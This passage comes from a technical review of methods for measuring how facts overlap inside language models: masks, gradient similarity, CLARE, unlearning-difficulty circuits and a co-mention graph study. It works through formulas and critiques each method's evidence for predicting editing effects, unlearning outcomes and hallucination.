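where *E*(*f*, other tasks) is the first point in training at which the model reliably retrieves the fact on some other task, and *E*(*t*) is the first point at which it retrieves at least a quarter of all facts on task *t*. Elhelo and colleagues checked this at 105 saved stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B. In 47.9% of 1,031 pairs, the fact emerged late or never. For the larger OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 50.3%. These figures depend on how reliable retrieval has to be. Under a stricter threshold, the failure rate was 49.2% for the smaller model but only 33.5% for the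 larger one.

A single store could also produce some of these failures, if a weakly stored fact is enough to choose an answer but not to produce one. To allow for this, Elhelo and colleagues modelled the log probability of each correct answer as the sum of one number for the fact and one for the task. The sum did not fit, because 23% of the variance in the final version of the 7B model came from particular combinations of fact and task. Some facts are unusually easy or hard to retrieve in a particular format, which a general difference in difficulty between formats can't explain.

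To look for the corresponding components, the researchers trained a mask for each pair. A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one for every attention head and MLP neuron in the model, in which a zero selects a component. Training adjusts the mask to minimise the sum

*L* = *L*(necessity) + *L*(sufficiency) + *L*(specificity) + 10 × *L*(sparsity)

Each term penalises a different fault:

- The necessity term is large if the model can still answer with the selected components switched off. It pushes the probability of the correct answer towards chance, which is 0 for generation tasks, 0.25 for a choice of four options and 0.5 for a true-or-false question.
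- For sufficiency, the researchers replace the subject's name with a meaningless placeholder and insert the activity that the selected components had on the original prompt. The term is large if this fails to restore the original probability of the answer.
- The specificity term is large if switching off the selected components changes the answers to other facts on the same task, or to the same fact on other tasks. It also penalises inserted activity that restores answers it shouldn't.
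- The sparsity term grows with the share of heads and neurons selected.

The paper's representative example is the official languages of countries in OLMo 2 7B. Switching off the selected components cut accuracy on the intended pair by 29–89%, depending on the task. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other tasks and on other facts in the same task. Inserting the components' activity into a prompt without the country's name recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy. The researchers tested the masks on wordings and facts kept out of training, but the results for this example come from only 22 facts.

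Elhelo and colleagues then combined the damage into an entanglement score:

Ent(*f*, *t*) = [(1 − target drop) + damage to other facts + damage to other tasks] / 3

The target drop is the loss of performance on the intended pair, and each damage term is an average. Suppose that switching off the components for France and Paris on open questions reduces accuracy by 80% on that question, by 3% on other capitals and by 7% on the same fact in other tasks. The score is ((1 − 0.80) + 0.03 + 0.07)/3 = 0.10. A score of zero means the researchers removed the fact completely without damaging anything else.

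The same 0.10 could come from a mask that removes the fact completely but reduces performance by 15% on other facts and 15% on other tasks. A mask that had no effect on anything would score 0.33, despite revealing no overlap. The score therefore combines failure to remove the fact, overlap with other facts, and overlap with other tasks. Only overlap with other facts is entanglement of the kind that might exist between France's capital and Japan's. Relating the score to errors caused by confusing facts would require reporting its parts separately.

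The average score across 15 combinations of model and dataset was 0.21 for discrimination tasks and 0.11 for generation tasks. True-or-false questions had the highest average, at 0.25. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that discrimination requires less knowledge of the fact. A model can choose Paris over Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia if it merely associates Paris with France, and that association may help it answer many other questions. Their training results fit this explanation. With true-or-false questions excluded as the target, facts learned through a discrimination task carried over to another task on time in 3–42% of cases, compared with 40–90% for facts learned through a generation task. Guessing may also explain some of the difference in scores, because a model that has lost a fact still gets about half of the true-or-false questions right, which limits how far its accuracy can fall.

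The researchers trained the masks for each fact one after another and barred each mask from using components that an earlier one had selected. The masks for two tasks on the same fact therefore share no components by design (their Jaccard overlap is zero), so only the damage can be used to detect a connection between the tasks. Masks trained without this restriction were still almost disjoint.

Training rewards a mask for sparing other facts and tasks, so a successful mask shows that researchers can remove some components separately. It doesn't show how much the model shares when it answers normally. The measured overlap also depends on how the model answers. When Gemma 2 9B answered questions about landmarks directly, switching off another task's most harmful components reduced its accuracy by at most 8%, but the loss was 11–31% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning apparently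 drew on components for several tasks, so two facts could look separate in short answers and overlap in longer ones.

The method requires a lot of computation because every pair needs its own 2,500 training steps. It also covers only facts that the model usually answers correctly in every format, with at least 85% accuracy on discrimination tasks and 75% on generation tasks, so the experiments don't measure entanglement for facts that the model tends to get wrong.

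### Gradients that point the same way

Another approach compares facts by their gradients, which avoids having to choose a set of components. The gradient of an answer's probability lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the probability changes as that weight increases. If two facts have similar gradients, a change to the weights that makes one answer more likely should also make the other more likely.

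Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, turned this idea into a measure called GradSim:

GradSim(*A*, *B*) = cos(∇*P*(*A*), ∇*P*(*B*))

*P*(*A*) and *P*(*B*) are the probabilities of the two original answers. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In a model with just two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96. A small step of size η along the gradient of *A* changes the probability of *B* by approximately

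η ∇*P*(*A*) · ∇*P*(*B*)

which is large when both gradients are long and their cosine is high. Real edits are not small steps along a gradient, so whether the cosine predicts their effects is a question for experiment.

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on ripple effects, the changes in other answers that follow an edit. For example, if a model is edited to make Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, it should also change his language from English to Arabic. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B using ROME and a related method, MEMIT, and measured whether the expected new answers became more likely. The correlation between GradSim and these changes in likelihood reached 0.85 in the best case. However, the results formed two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim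 can't rank the cases within either of them.

Gradient similarity can also be high between statements that contradict each other. The gradients for the original DiCaprio statement and its negation were very similar, and after the edit the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". When the researchers edited the bilingual model Baichuan in one language and tested it in the other, similarity was mostly near zero and the edits rarely carried over. GradSim therefore measures overlap in the weights, which does not always match overlap in meaning.

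In an appendix, Qin and colleagues report that GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in log probability of facts that should have stayed the same after the edit. They take this as evidence that the measure is specific to ripple effects. But it also means that GradSim did not predict which facts an edit would damage, which makes this their most important result for entanglement as a source of errors.

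They also used gradients to argue that wording matters little. The total size of the gradient followed a very similar pattern across the layers of a Llama 7B model for three wordings of one fact about DiCaprio's currency. This is limited evidence against the task-specific components found by Elhelo and colleagues, because two wordings can depend on the same layers and still use different weights within them.

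### Vectors that point the same way

Editing one fact can do extensive damage to others with no obvious link to it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) reports severe effects on 16.51% of unrelated facts, even with a state-of-the-art editing method. In March 2026, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues proposed a measure in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* that takes less computation to predict such damage before the edit.

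CLARE, short for Critical Layer Representation Entanglement, uses the vector at the last token of the subject's name. It takes this vector from the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for facts, which is layer 9 in Llama 3 8B. For two facts *i* and *j* with vectors *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, the score is essentially

CLARE(*i*, *j*) = cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) = (*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ) / (‖*h*ᵢ‖ ‖*h*ⱼ‖)

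An edit changes how an MLP layer responds to one vector, so it should also change how the layer responds to similar vectors. Calculating the score only requires running the model on each prompt up to that layer, while GradSim needs a full forward and backward pass to obtain the gradient. For Llama 3, the vector stored for each fact takes up about 16 kilobytes, while the full gradient takes up 32 gigabytes.

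The researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models and edited one fact in each pair with five methods. For the other fact, they measured the absolute change in the log probability of its original answer and the shift in the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary. The table shows the range of rank correlations across the five methods.

| Model | Outcome | GradSim | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
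| GPT-2 XL | Change in the original answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | Shift in all token scores | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Change in the original answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | Shift in all token scores | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Change in the original answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | Shift in all token scores | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

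GradSim does better in the CLARE experiment than in Qin and colleagues' test on facts that should not change, possibly because Qin and colleagues recorded whether the answer became more or less likely, while Baser and colleagues recorded only the size of the change. An overlap measure might identify which facts an edit will disturb without showing whether the edit will make the correct answers more or less likely. In the CLARE experiment, a correct answer that becomes more certain counts as a ripple effect, even though it isn't an error.

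The correlations may also overstate how well CLARE would do on randomly chosen facts. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, as measured in a trial edit with one of the five methods. This includes more extreme cases than a random sample would, which usually raises a correlation. The exact values are also uncertain, because a separate comparison of layers, which the paper describes as using the same pairs, gives correlations of only 0.62–0.71 for Llama 3 at the layer used in the main test, compared with 0.80–0.88 in the table. The lower values are still above GradSim's.

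The score also depends on the wording of the prompt, even when the model's weights stay the same. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is" and "Angela Merkel's birthplace is", the relation comes after the name and can't affect the name's vector, so the score is exactly 1. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first and can affect the vector, so the score can be different.

This makes the large maps that CLARE can produce harder to interpret. Baser and colleagues applied CLARE to 11,427 facts and linked any two whose score exceeded 0.7. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship was linked to 1,257 other facts, and Audrey Hepburn's places of birth and death each had more than 1,200 links. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links connected facts about different subjects. The five most connected facts all have prompts beginning with "The name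 of the country of citizenship of" or "The place of". Since the collection has only 212 prompt formats, some of these links may reflect similar phrasing rather than shared knowledge.

### Circuits that resemble hard cases

A fact that shares its components with other facts should be difficult to unlearn, or remove from the model, without side effects. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this difficulty from the connections a model uses. They call their score Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD).

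They started by finding the circuit for each item to be forgotten. Cutting thousands of connections one by one would be slow, so they estimated the importance of each connection with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, its score is

Δ*a*ᵤ × ∫₀¹ ∂*m*/∂*a*ᵥ dα

Δ*a*ᵤ is the change in the activity of *u* between the original input and an altered one. The integral averages how strongly the model's output *m* responds to the activity of *v* as the input moves from one version to the other. If no suitable altered input exists, the method can set the activity to zero instead. The researchers then represent the circuit as a list with a 1 for each connection in the circuit and a 0 for every other connection.

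They also need an example of an easy circuit and a hard one. To get these, they searched for the items that the model forgot most and least readily in actual unlearning runs, repeated the runs five times and kept only the items that came up every time. If *s*(easy) and *s*(hard) are a new circuit's similarities to the two reference circuits, its score is

CUD = (1 − *s*(easy)) / [(1 − *s*(easy)) + (1 − *s*(hard))]

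A circuit with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy reference and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. A score near 0 indicates an easy item, and a score near 1 indicates a hard one. A score of 0.5 is less informative because a circuit can get it by closely resembling both references or by resembling neither.

The main test used TOFU, a set of invented author profiles that a model learns and then has to forget. The researchers used the score to choose an easy set and a hard set of items to replace the usual set, then applied four unlearning methods. On a scale where 100 is complete forgetting, the average was 57.8 for the usual set, 61.1 for the easy set and 43.7 for the hard set. The hard set reduced forgetting by 10.2 to 18.3 points, depending on the method. Replacing cosine similarity with the Jaccard index or another similarity measure gave broadly similar results.

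This is good evidence that the score identifies difficult items in TOFU, but the score partly depends on unlearning, despite being called a "pre-unlearning metric". The researchers took the reference circuits from TOFU items whose unlearning outcomes they had already observed. They also used a loss based on GradDiff, one of the four methods in the test. When they chose the references with a different method's loss, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.76. A stricter test would use reference circuits from one dataset to predict difficulty in another.

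CUD also doesn't measure overlap between two facts, because the circuits for both could resemble the hard reference without affecting each other. In these experiments, hard items depended on longer, deeper routes that ended closer to the output, while easy items relied more on connections in early and middle layers. Cheng and colleagues interpret the hard items as more entangled because removing them also lowered performance by an average of 2.4 points on knowledge the model was supposed to keep. That average doesn't show which retained facts the model got worse at, or whether those facts shared connections with the deleted ones.

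### Do most neurons have one main job?

The expected overlap also depends on how often individual neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. If many do, facts with nothing in common will regularly share neurons. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats them as widespread in large language models.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American startup that studies the internals of AI models, disputed this in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Long extracts appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Cammarata counts neuron "poles", apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

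Cammarata argues that many neurons only looked polysemantic because researchers had not found what the things they responded to had in common. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and became a standard example of unrelated concepts packed together. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes. He also describes a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect a wider range of related things during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", where those letters aren't next to each other.

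The large increase over earlier figures partly reflects a change of method. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The older result came from a demanding automated test in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each neuron. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of about 307,000 explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity. A neuron can have a recognisable main meaning and still fail that test. thezvi also cautions against reading the results as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

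Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper has yet to appear. Nanda is also concerned that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. This matters for measuring factual overlap because switching off a neuron removes all its effects, including any offshoots and weak activity that its label leaves out.

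Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, a neuron with a single function can contribute to many facts. A neuron devoted to currencies, for example, could help produce the words "yen", "peso" and "rupee". Facts about currencies would then have a high Jaccard overlap with one another but little with facts about mother tongues. Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons in BERT showed this pattern. Cammarata's claim therefore implies that facts should overlap more when they are more similar, at least as the network represents them.

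That similarity may not be obvious to a person. In one of his examples, a neuron in a frontier model responded mainly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and passages of Bengali. The addresses contained "pr" words once decoded. An experimenter who saw an edit to an English answer affect a Bengali one might think the two answers were unrelated, even though the neuron had a single function.

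Facts stored in different neurons can also overlap. Two single-purpose neurons can add patterns to the residual stream that point in similar directions, and CLARE would then give their facts a high score even if the facts shared no neurons. The facts could also depend on the same attention heads, which Elhelo and colleagues' masks include but a count of shared neurons leaves out. A more direct test of Cammarata's claim would be to switch off neurons with a known main function and measure how much accuracy the model loses on facts unrelated to that function.

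### What researchers have tested the measures against

None of the studies behind these measures tested whether greater overlap makes a model more likely to hallucinate. Studies that come closer to testing this use other measures, such as graphs of names that occur together in text or the overlap between facts' key vectors during fine-tuning.

| Measure | What it requires | What researchers compared it with | Tested against hallucination? |
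|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge neurons (Dai and colleagues) | Gradients for each neuron on several wordings of a fact | Whether two facts have the same relation | No |
| Mask-based entanglement (Elhelo and colleagues) | A trained mask for every fact and task | How readily facts learned on one task carry over to others | No |
| GradSim (Qin and colleagues) | A full forward and backward pass for each fact | Effects of editing | No, only editing |
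| CLARE (Baser and colleagues) | A partial forward pass for each fact | Effects of editing | No, only editing |
| CUD (Cheng and colleagues) | A circuit for each item and two reference circuits from earlier unlearning runs | Success of unlearning | No, only unlearning |

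## Does a graph of names that occur together predict recall and hallucination?

In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) related a score they call "knowledge entanglement" to both correct and hallucinated answers. They calculate it from a co-mention graph, which links two names if they occur together in a text, so they don't need to look at the model's components. They call the framework SKEB, after its three parts: the stimulus (how the prompt is worded), knowledge entanglement and the model's behaviour.

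The paper mainly studies which knowledge survives unlearning. It claims that a high score causes a fact to be more likely to survive one unlearning method and less likely to survive another. It also fits a predictor of recall, which reached an AUROC of up to 0.834 on held-out data.

### A score for the names in a prompt

Shah and colleagues built two graphs. One comes from the seven Harry Potter books and has 1,296 entities (characters, places, objects and events) joined by 35,922 links. The weight of a link depends on how often the two entities appear in the same chapter. The other graph comes from Wikipedia articles about people who served in the US Senate between 2000 and 2010, and has 1,550 entities and 53,835 links.

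The Harry Potter and senators graphs differ little in density. By the researchers' own counts, links make up 4.3% of all possible pairs in the Harry Potter graph and 4.5% in the senators graph. The researchers chose these domains partly because they regard the first graph as sparse and the second as dense, but with so small a difference, comparing them can't show much about the effect of density.

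To score a prompt, the researchers take the entities it names and the links between them, then calculate nine metrics. Suppose a prompt mentions Harry, a classmate and the classmate's aunt once each. Harry and the classmate share ten chapters, the classmate and the aunt share four, and Harry and the aunt share none. If each shared chapter adds one to the weight of a link, the metrics have these values:

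| Group | Metric | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection strength | M1, M2 | Sum of the link weights | 14 |
| Connection strength | M3 | Average weight of a link | 7 |
| Importance of the names | M4 | Mentions per name | 1 |
| Importance of the names | M5 | Average number of links each name has | 1.33 |
| Shape of the graph | M6 | Share of possible links that exist | 0.67 |
| Shape of the graph | M7 | Average number of steps between two names | 1.33 |
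| Shape of the graph | M8 | Links divided by names | 0.67 |
| Influence | M9 | Mentions, discounted by distance from a central name | 2.57 |

M1's name suggests a count of links, but its printed formula matches M2's. M5 is always twice M8. Shah and colleagues acknowledge both duplications, which leave seven distinct metrics.

Their main results use M9, the distance-weighted influence score:

M9 = Σ freq(*n*) × 0.85^hops(*n*)

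The sum is over the names in the prompt, freq(*n*) is the number of times the prompt mentions name *n*, and hops(*n*) is the number of steps from that name to the nearest "anchor". The Harry Potter anchors are the most prominent characters in an existing set of prompts. The senators' anchors are the ten senators mentioned most in the prompts, plus the entities that lie on the largest number of shortest paths through the graph. If Harry is the only anchor in the example, he contributes 1, the classmate contributes 0.85 and the aunt contributes 0.85² = 0.7225, for a total of 2.57.

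Distance makes little difference in this formula, since a name two steps from an anchor still counts 72% as much as the anchor. The average entity has 55 links in the Harry Potter graph and 69 in the senators graph, so most names are probably only a step or two from an anchor. M9 is therefore probably close to a count of the names in the prompt.

The score also doesn't depend on which fact the prompt is about. "What house was Draco Malfoy in?" gets the same score as a question about his birthday, because both name only Draco. The answer, Slytherin, isn't in the prompt, so it doesn't affect the score. M9 therefore measures the entanglement of a prompt rather than of a factual association, and it can't separate the facts about Draco that a model can recall from those it can't.

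One published score doesn't fit the formula. In an example from Shah and colleagues, rewording a Harry Potter prompt raises its score from 1.37 to 71.2 and recall from 0.0% to 23.3%. Each mention adds at most 1, so a score of 71.2 would require at least 72 mentions in a single prompt. An earlier version of the paper charts average scores rescaled from 0 to 100, and the example may use a similar scale.

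### Two ways to make a model forget

The experiments used OPT-2.7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. Shah and colleagues wrote or collected 300 base questions for each domain and had GPT-4 produce three persuasive versions of each, one appealing to emotion, one to logic and one to authority, for a total of 1,200 prompts per domain. Each model answered them in its original state, after unlearning with the WHP method, and after unlearning with the GA+KL method.

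WHP is named after *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which developed the method to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B. It trains the model to continue the text of the books as if it had never been trained on them. It is hard to work out what such a model would write, so the paper combines two techniques to estimate it.

One technique trains a copy of the model further on the books. Tokens that this "reinforced" copy scores more highly than the original are probably specific to Harry Potter, so the method lowers their scores:

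*v*(generic) = *v*(original) − α × ReLU(*v*(reinforced) − *v*(original))

Each *v* is a list of scores for every token in the vocabulary, α is a positive constant, and ReLU sets negative differences to zero. The other technique replaces distinctive names with generic ones, such as "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy", and records how the original model continues the altered text. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the generic continuations after the unaltered text. In one test, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero within 120 training steps.

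WHP is awkward to use in a study of hallucination because it teaches the model to produce fluent, false continuations. A hallucination after WHP may therefore be a sign that the method worked. When asked who Harry Potter was, for example, Eldan and Russinovich's model called him a British actor, writer and director, and said his two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon".

GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities has moved from another. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make it less probable. As *TOFU* (2024) defines the combination, training minimises

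*L* = −*L*(forget) + KL(original ‖ current)

*L*(forget) is the model's prediction error on the text it should forget, so the minus sign rewards larger errors. The KL term is averaged over text the model should still handle normally, and it grows as the model's predictions on that text diverge from the original ones.

Eldan and Russinovich tried rewarding errors and found the results unpromising. In their example of the problem, Harry says, "Hello. My name is", and penalising "Harry" as the next word would damage the model's understanding of "my name is" more than its knowledge of the books.

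Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that training a model to forget by gradient ascent rapidly degrades it. In a simple classifier, they show that the gradient stays about the same size after the model has forgotten an example, so further training keeps moving the weights away from their original values. On biographies of invented authors, models trained with methods based on gradient ascent often produced repeated words or gibberish.

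Shah and colleagues found that their unlearned models kept 93–95% of their performance on a general benchmark. WHP lowered recall on direct questions by 5 to 30 percentage points, and GA+KL by 27 to 42 points. The benchmark does not show whether GA+KL models still write coherent answers about Harry Potter or the senators, the subjects they were trained to get wrong.

### How the researchers graded the answers

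The paper divides responses into three categories. Factual recall reproduces correct information about the domain. Non-factual content is plausible but incorrect. Hallucination is fabricated content, content unrelated to the domain, or incoherent text.

Three small OpenAI models graded the answers, but their instructions define two of the categories differently from the paper. Under the instructions, subjective or unverifiable statements are non-factual, and fabricated or false ones are hallucinated. "Draco Malfoy was in Hufflepuff" is therefore non-factual by the paper's definition but hallucinated by the judges' instructions. The paper also counts gibberish as hallucination, even though it isn't a fluent false answer.

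The judges also saw only the response, not the question or the correct answer. A true sentence about another subject could count as factual, as could a detail the model had copied from the prompt. A judge given only the word "Slytherin" could not tell whether it was right.

The researchers used responses labelled by four people to align the judges' rubric with human judgment, which should have reduced these errors. Shah and colleagues also report that the judges agreed on their top two categories in 98% of cases, but there were only three categories, so this could just mean that they agreed on which one was lowest.

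### The correlation reverses after gradient ascent

The table gives the correlation between M9 and factual recall, with its range across the models and domains. It also gives the coefficient of M9 in a regression for hallucination. A negative coefficient means that hallucination becomes less likely as M9 rises.

| Condition | Correlation with recall | Coefficient for hallucination |
|---|---|---|
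| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 | −0.87 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 | −0.235 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 | +0.576 |

Before unlearning, prompts with more names, or more central ones, got more correct information and fewer hallucinations. Only this row is relevant to ordinary hallucination, because the other two describe models trained to give wrong answers. The relationship is moderate. M9 accounts for 15–26% of the variation in recall before unlearning, 3–11% after WHP and 2–6% after GA+KL (squared correlations).

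The reversal after GA+KL appeared in all eight combinations of model and domain. It also appeared in each of the four wordings, with average correlations between −0.20 and −0.22, so it does not come from one persuasive style with unusual scores.

Shah and colleagues explain the positive correlations using spreading activation, a theory of human memory in which recalling one concept partly activates linked concepts. On this view, a prompt that names well-connected entities gives the model more routes to the answer. They suggest the reversal occurs because well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts that the model is being trained to forget, so gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly.

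However, these results could arise without a graph in the model's weights. Central characters appear more often in the books and in everything written about them, and models are generally more accurate about things that appear often in their training text. Calderon and colleagues' results for popular Wikipedia pages fit this pattern. *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) also reports that models are more accurate about entities with more links in a knowledge graph. Shah and colleagues' regression includes the model's size, the unlearning method, the domain and the wording, but none of these measures how often a fact occurs in the training text.

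Frequency may help explain the reversal too. Central names occur in more of the text to be forgotten, so gradient ascent trains the model against them more often. If the model then responds to those names with gibberish, recall falls and hallucination, as the paper defines it, rises. This could produce both the negative correlation and the positive hallucination coefficient, even if the stored facts remained intact.

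We can't tell from the reversed sign of the correlation whether GA+KL damages the representation of a fact or only keeps the model from expressing it. Shah and colleagues argue that merely suppressing the model's output could not have reversed the sign. This is true of uniform suppression, which would shrink the correlation towards zero, but suppression that is strongest for prominent names could reverse it.

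The reversal also appears to conflict with an earlier paper, *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), which found that facts that appeared often in the training data were harder to remove, both in small GPT-2 models trained on invented biographies and in OLMo 7B. The results may not actually conflict, since frequency and M9 are different measures. The outcome could also depend on the unlearning method or on how long training continues.

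*PreUnlearn* (2026), which shares two authors with the SKEB study, tested ways to predict which other knowledge unlearning would damage. The best predictors compared the deleted text with the test text, for instance by the similarity of their average vectors. Properties of the deleted text alone predicted less. M9 does not make this comparison directly, although the senators' anchors come partly from names that are frequent in the prompts about the material to be forgotten.

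### Rewriting the prompts

To test whether changing the score affects recall, Shah and colleagues selected 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts in each domain. A language model rewrote the low-scoring prompts to name more entities and the high-scoring ones to name fewer. The researchers kept a rewrite only if the score moved as intended and a comparison of text embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, indicated that the meaning had stayed the same. The unlearned models then answered both versions. The table gives their average factual recall.

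| Prompts | Method | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores, raised | WHP | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| High scores, lowered | WHP | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Low scores, raised | GA+KL | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| High scores, lowered | GA+KL | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Recall and the score moved in the same direction under WHP and in opposite directions under GA+KL, as expected from the correlations. Shah and colleagues call this their central evidence that unlearning acts on the structure of the model's knowledge.

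The rewrites changed the score, but they also changed how much detail each sentence gave. One of the published examples began as "Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle." The rewritten version names the spell, two of the friends, a place and the battle. Another rewrite removed detail, turning a sentence about Senators Clinton, Obama, Biden and Kerry into "Several senators co-sponsored the climate legislation." A reader who knew the subject well could say more about the detailed version of each sentence, because the vague version leaves out what it refers to.

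Adding names also gives the model cues for retrieval. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found that models use the named entities in a prompt to retrieve memorised statements, and that replacing the names changes their behaviour considerably. The detailed prompt also supplies facts that the model can repeat, and judges who can't see the prompt may count this as recall.

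These explanations fit WHP but not GA+KL, where adding names lowered recall. The GA+KL result could be explained if prominent names trigger the damage from gradient ascent. A prompt about "several senators" might not trigger it, and the model might then give a fluent, generic reply that the judges consider verifiable. Checking this would require showing the judges the prompts and correct answers, and counting incoherent responses separately.

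The GA+KL recall figures also conflict with the reported correlations for GA+KL, which are all negative. Among prompts in their original wording, high-scoring ones had a recall of 0.37 and low-scoring ones had 0.13, which implies a positive relationship. Prompts at the extremes need not follow the overall trend, but a nearly threefold difference in the opposite direction needs an explanation.

Under GA+KL, the rewritten prompts also behave differently from prompts whose scores were already high or low. Raising low scores produced a recall of 0.04, compared with 0.37 for prompts that already had high scores. Lowering high scores produced 0.62, compared with 0.13 for prompts that already had low scores. Under WHP, the corresponding pairs are close, at 0.69 and 0.74 for high scores and 0.12 and 0.11 for low scores. The paper does not report how closely the rewritten scores matched the natural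 ones. If they were close, something besides M9 must account for most of the difference under GA+KL.

One of the two tables in the paper labels its rows "Intervene to Low" and "Intervene to High", which reads as the reverse of the description in the text. Swapping the rows would make the original GA+KL values agree with their negative correlation but make the WHP values contradict their positive one, so a labelling error doesn't resolve the problem.

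A more controlled experiment would add names that raise the score without helping to answer the question, and compare them with equally long additions that leave the score unchanged. Another way to test the causal claim is to change the training data, as *Rewriting History* (2025) did for simpler co-occurrence. It replaced training documents that lacked both the subject and the object of a fact with documents that contained both, then trained the model again. Accuracy rose on the chosen facts and barely changed on the others. This is good evidence that co-occurrence in training promotes recall, although other documents also contributed. It doesn't show that the distance between a name and the central characters has any effect.

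### The held-out scores

Shah and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of predictors into a probability, to predict factual recall. On held-out data, its accuracy was 0.757 to 0.784 and its AUROC was 0.799 to 0.834.

These scores measure recall and do not show that the graph predicts hallucination. An answer that fails to recall a fact may be vague, plausible but wrong, or an admission of ignorance. For hallucination, Shah and colleagues report only how well a regression fits all the data, so its accuracy on new answers is unknown.

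It is also unclear how much M9 contributes to the prediction of recall. The regression knows the model's size, the unlearning method, the domain and the wording, and Shah and colleagues give no score for those predictors without M9. They could be enough to predict a good deal. Suppose that a model recalls 60% of facts before unlearning and 20% afterwards, a drop within the range reported for GA+KL. A predictor that knows only whether the model has undergone unlearning gives every answer one of two scores. In a sample of 100 answers from each state:

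- 80 answers show recall, of which 60 come from the original model and 20 from the unlearned one.
- 120 answers show no recall, of which 40 come from the original model and 80 from the unlearned one.
- Of the 80 × 120 = 9,600 possible pairs, the predictor ranks 60 × 80 = 4,800 correctly. In another 60 × 40 + 20 × 80 = 4,000 pairs, both answers come from the same state and tie.

With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000)/9,600 = 0.71. This predictor uses no information about the question, the names in it or any graph. Adding the model's size, the domain and the wording would probably raise the AUROC.

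The results for individual metrics add to the doubt. In a discussion of M1, M4 and M6, Shah and colleagues report that a metric used alone had an AUROC of about 0.51, barely better than chance. Each of those three has a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98 with M9, so M9 alone is unlikely to do much better.

Part of the explanation may be that score and recall are positively correlated before unlearning and after WHP, but negatively correlated after GA+KL. A regression on a single metric can't account for the unlearning method, so these trends partly cancel. They shouldn't cancel completely, because the midpoints of the three ranges of correlations (about +0.45, +0.25 and −0.20) average +0.17, which would usually give an AUROC nearer 0.6 than 0.5. Some of the discrepancy could also arise because the published correlations remove average differences in score between the four wordings, and the single-metric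 regressions may not.

The correlation of 0.98 between M4 and M9 is surprising given the printed formulas. M4 is the average number of mentions per name, which should be close to 1 in most short prompts, while M9 is roughly the total number of mentions. A prompt that names five people once each would have an M4 of 1 and an M9 of up to 5. Prompts without any recognised names would score zero on both metrics, which could explain some of the correlation. The researchers may also have calculated or scaled the metrics differently from how the paper describes them.

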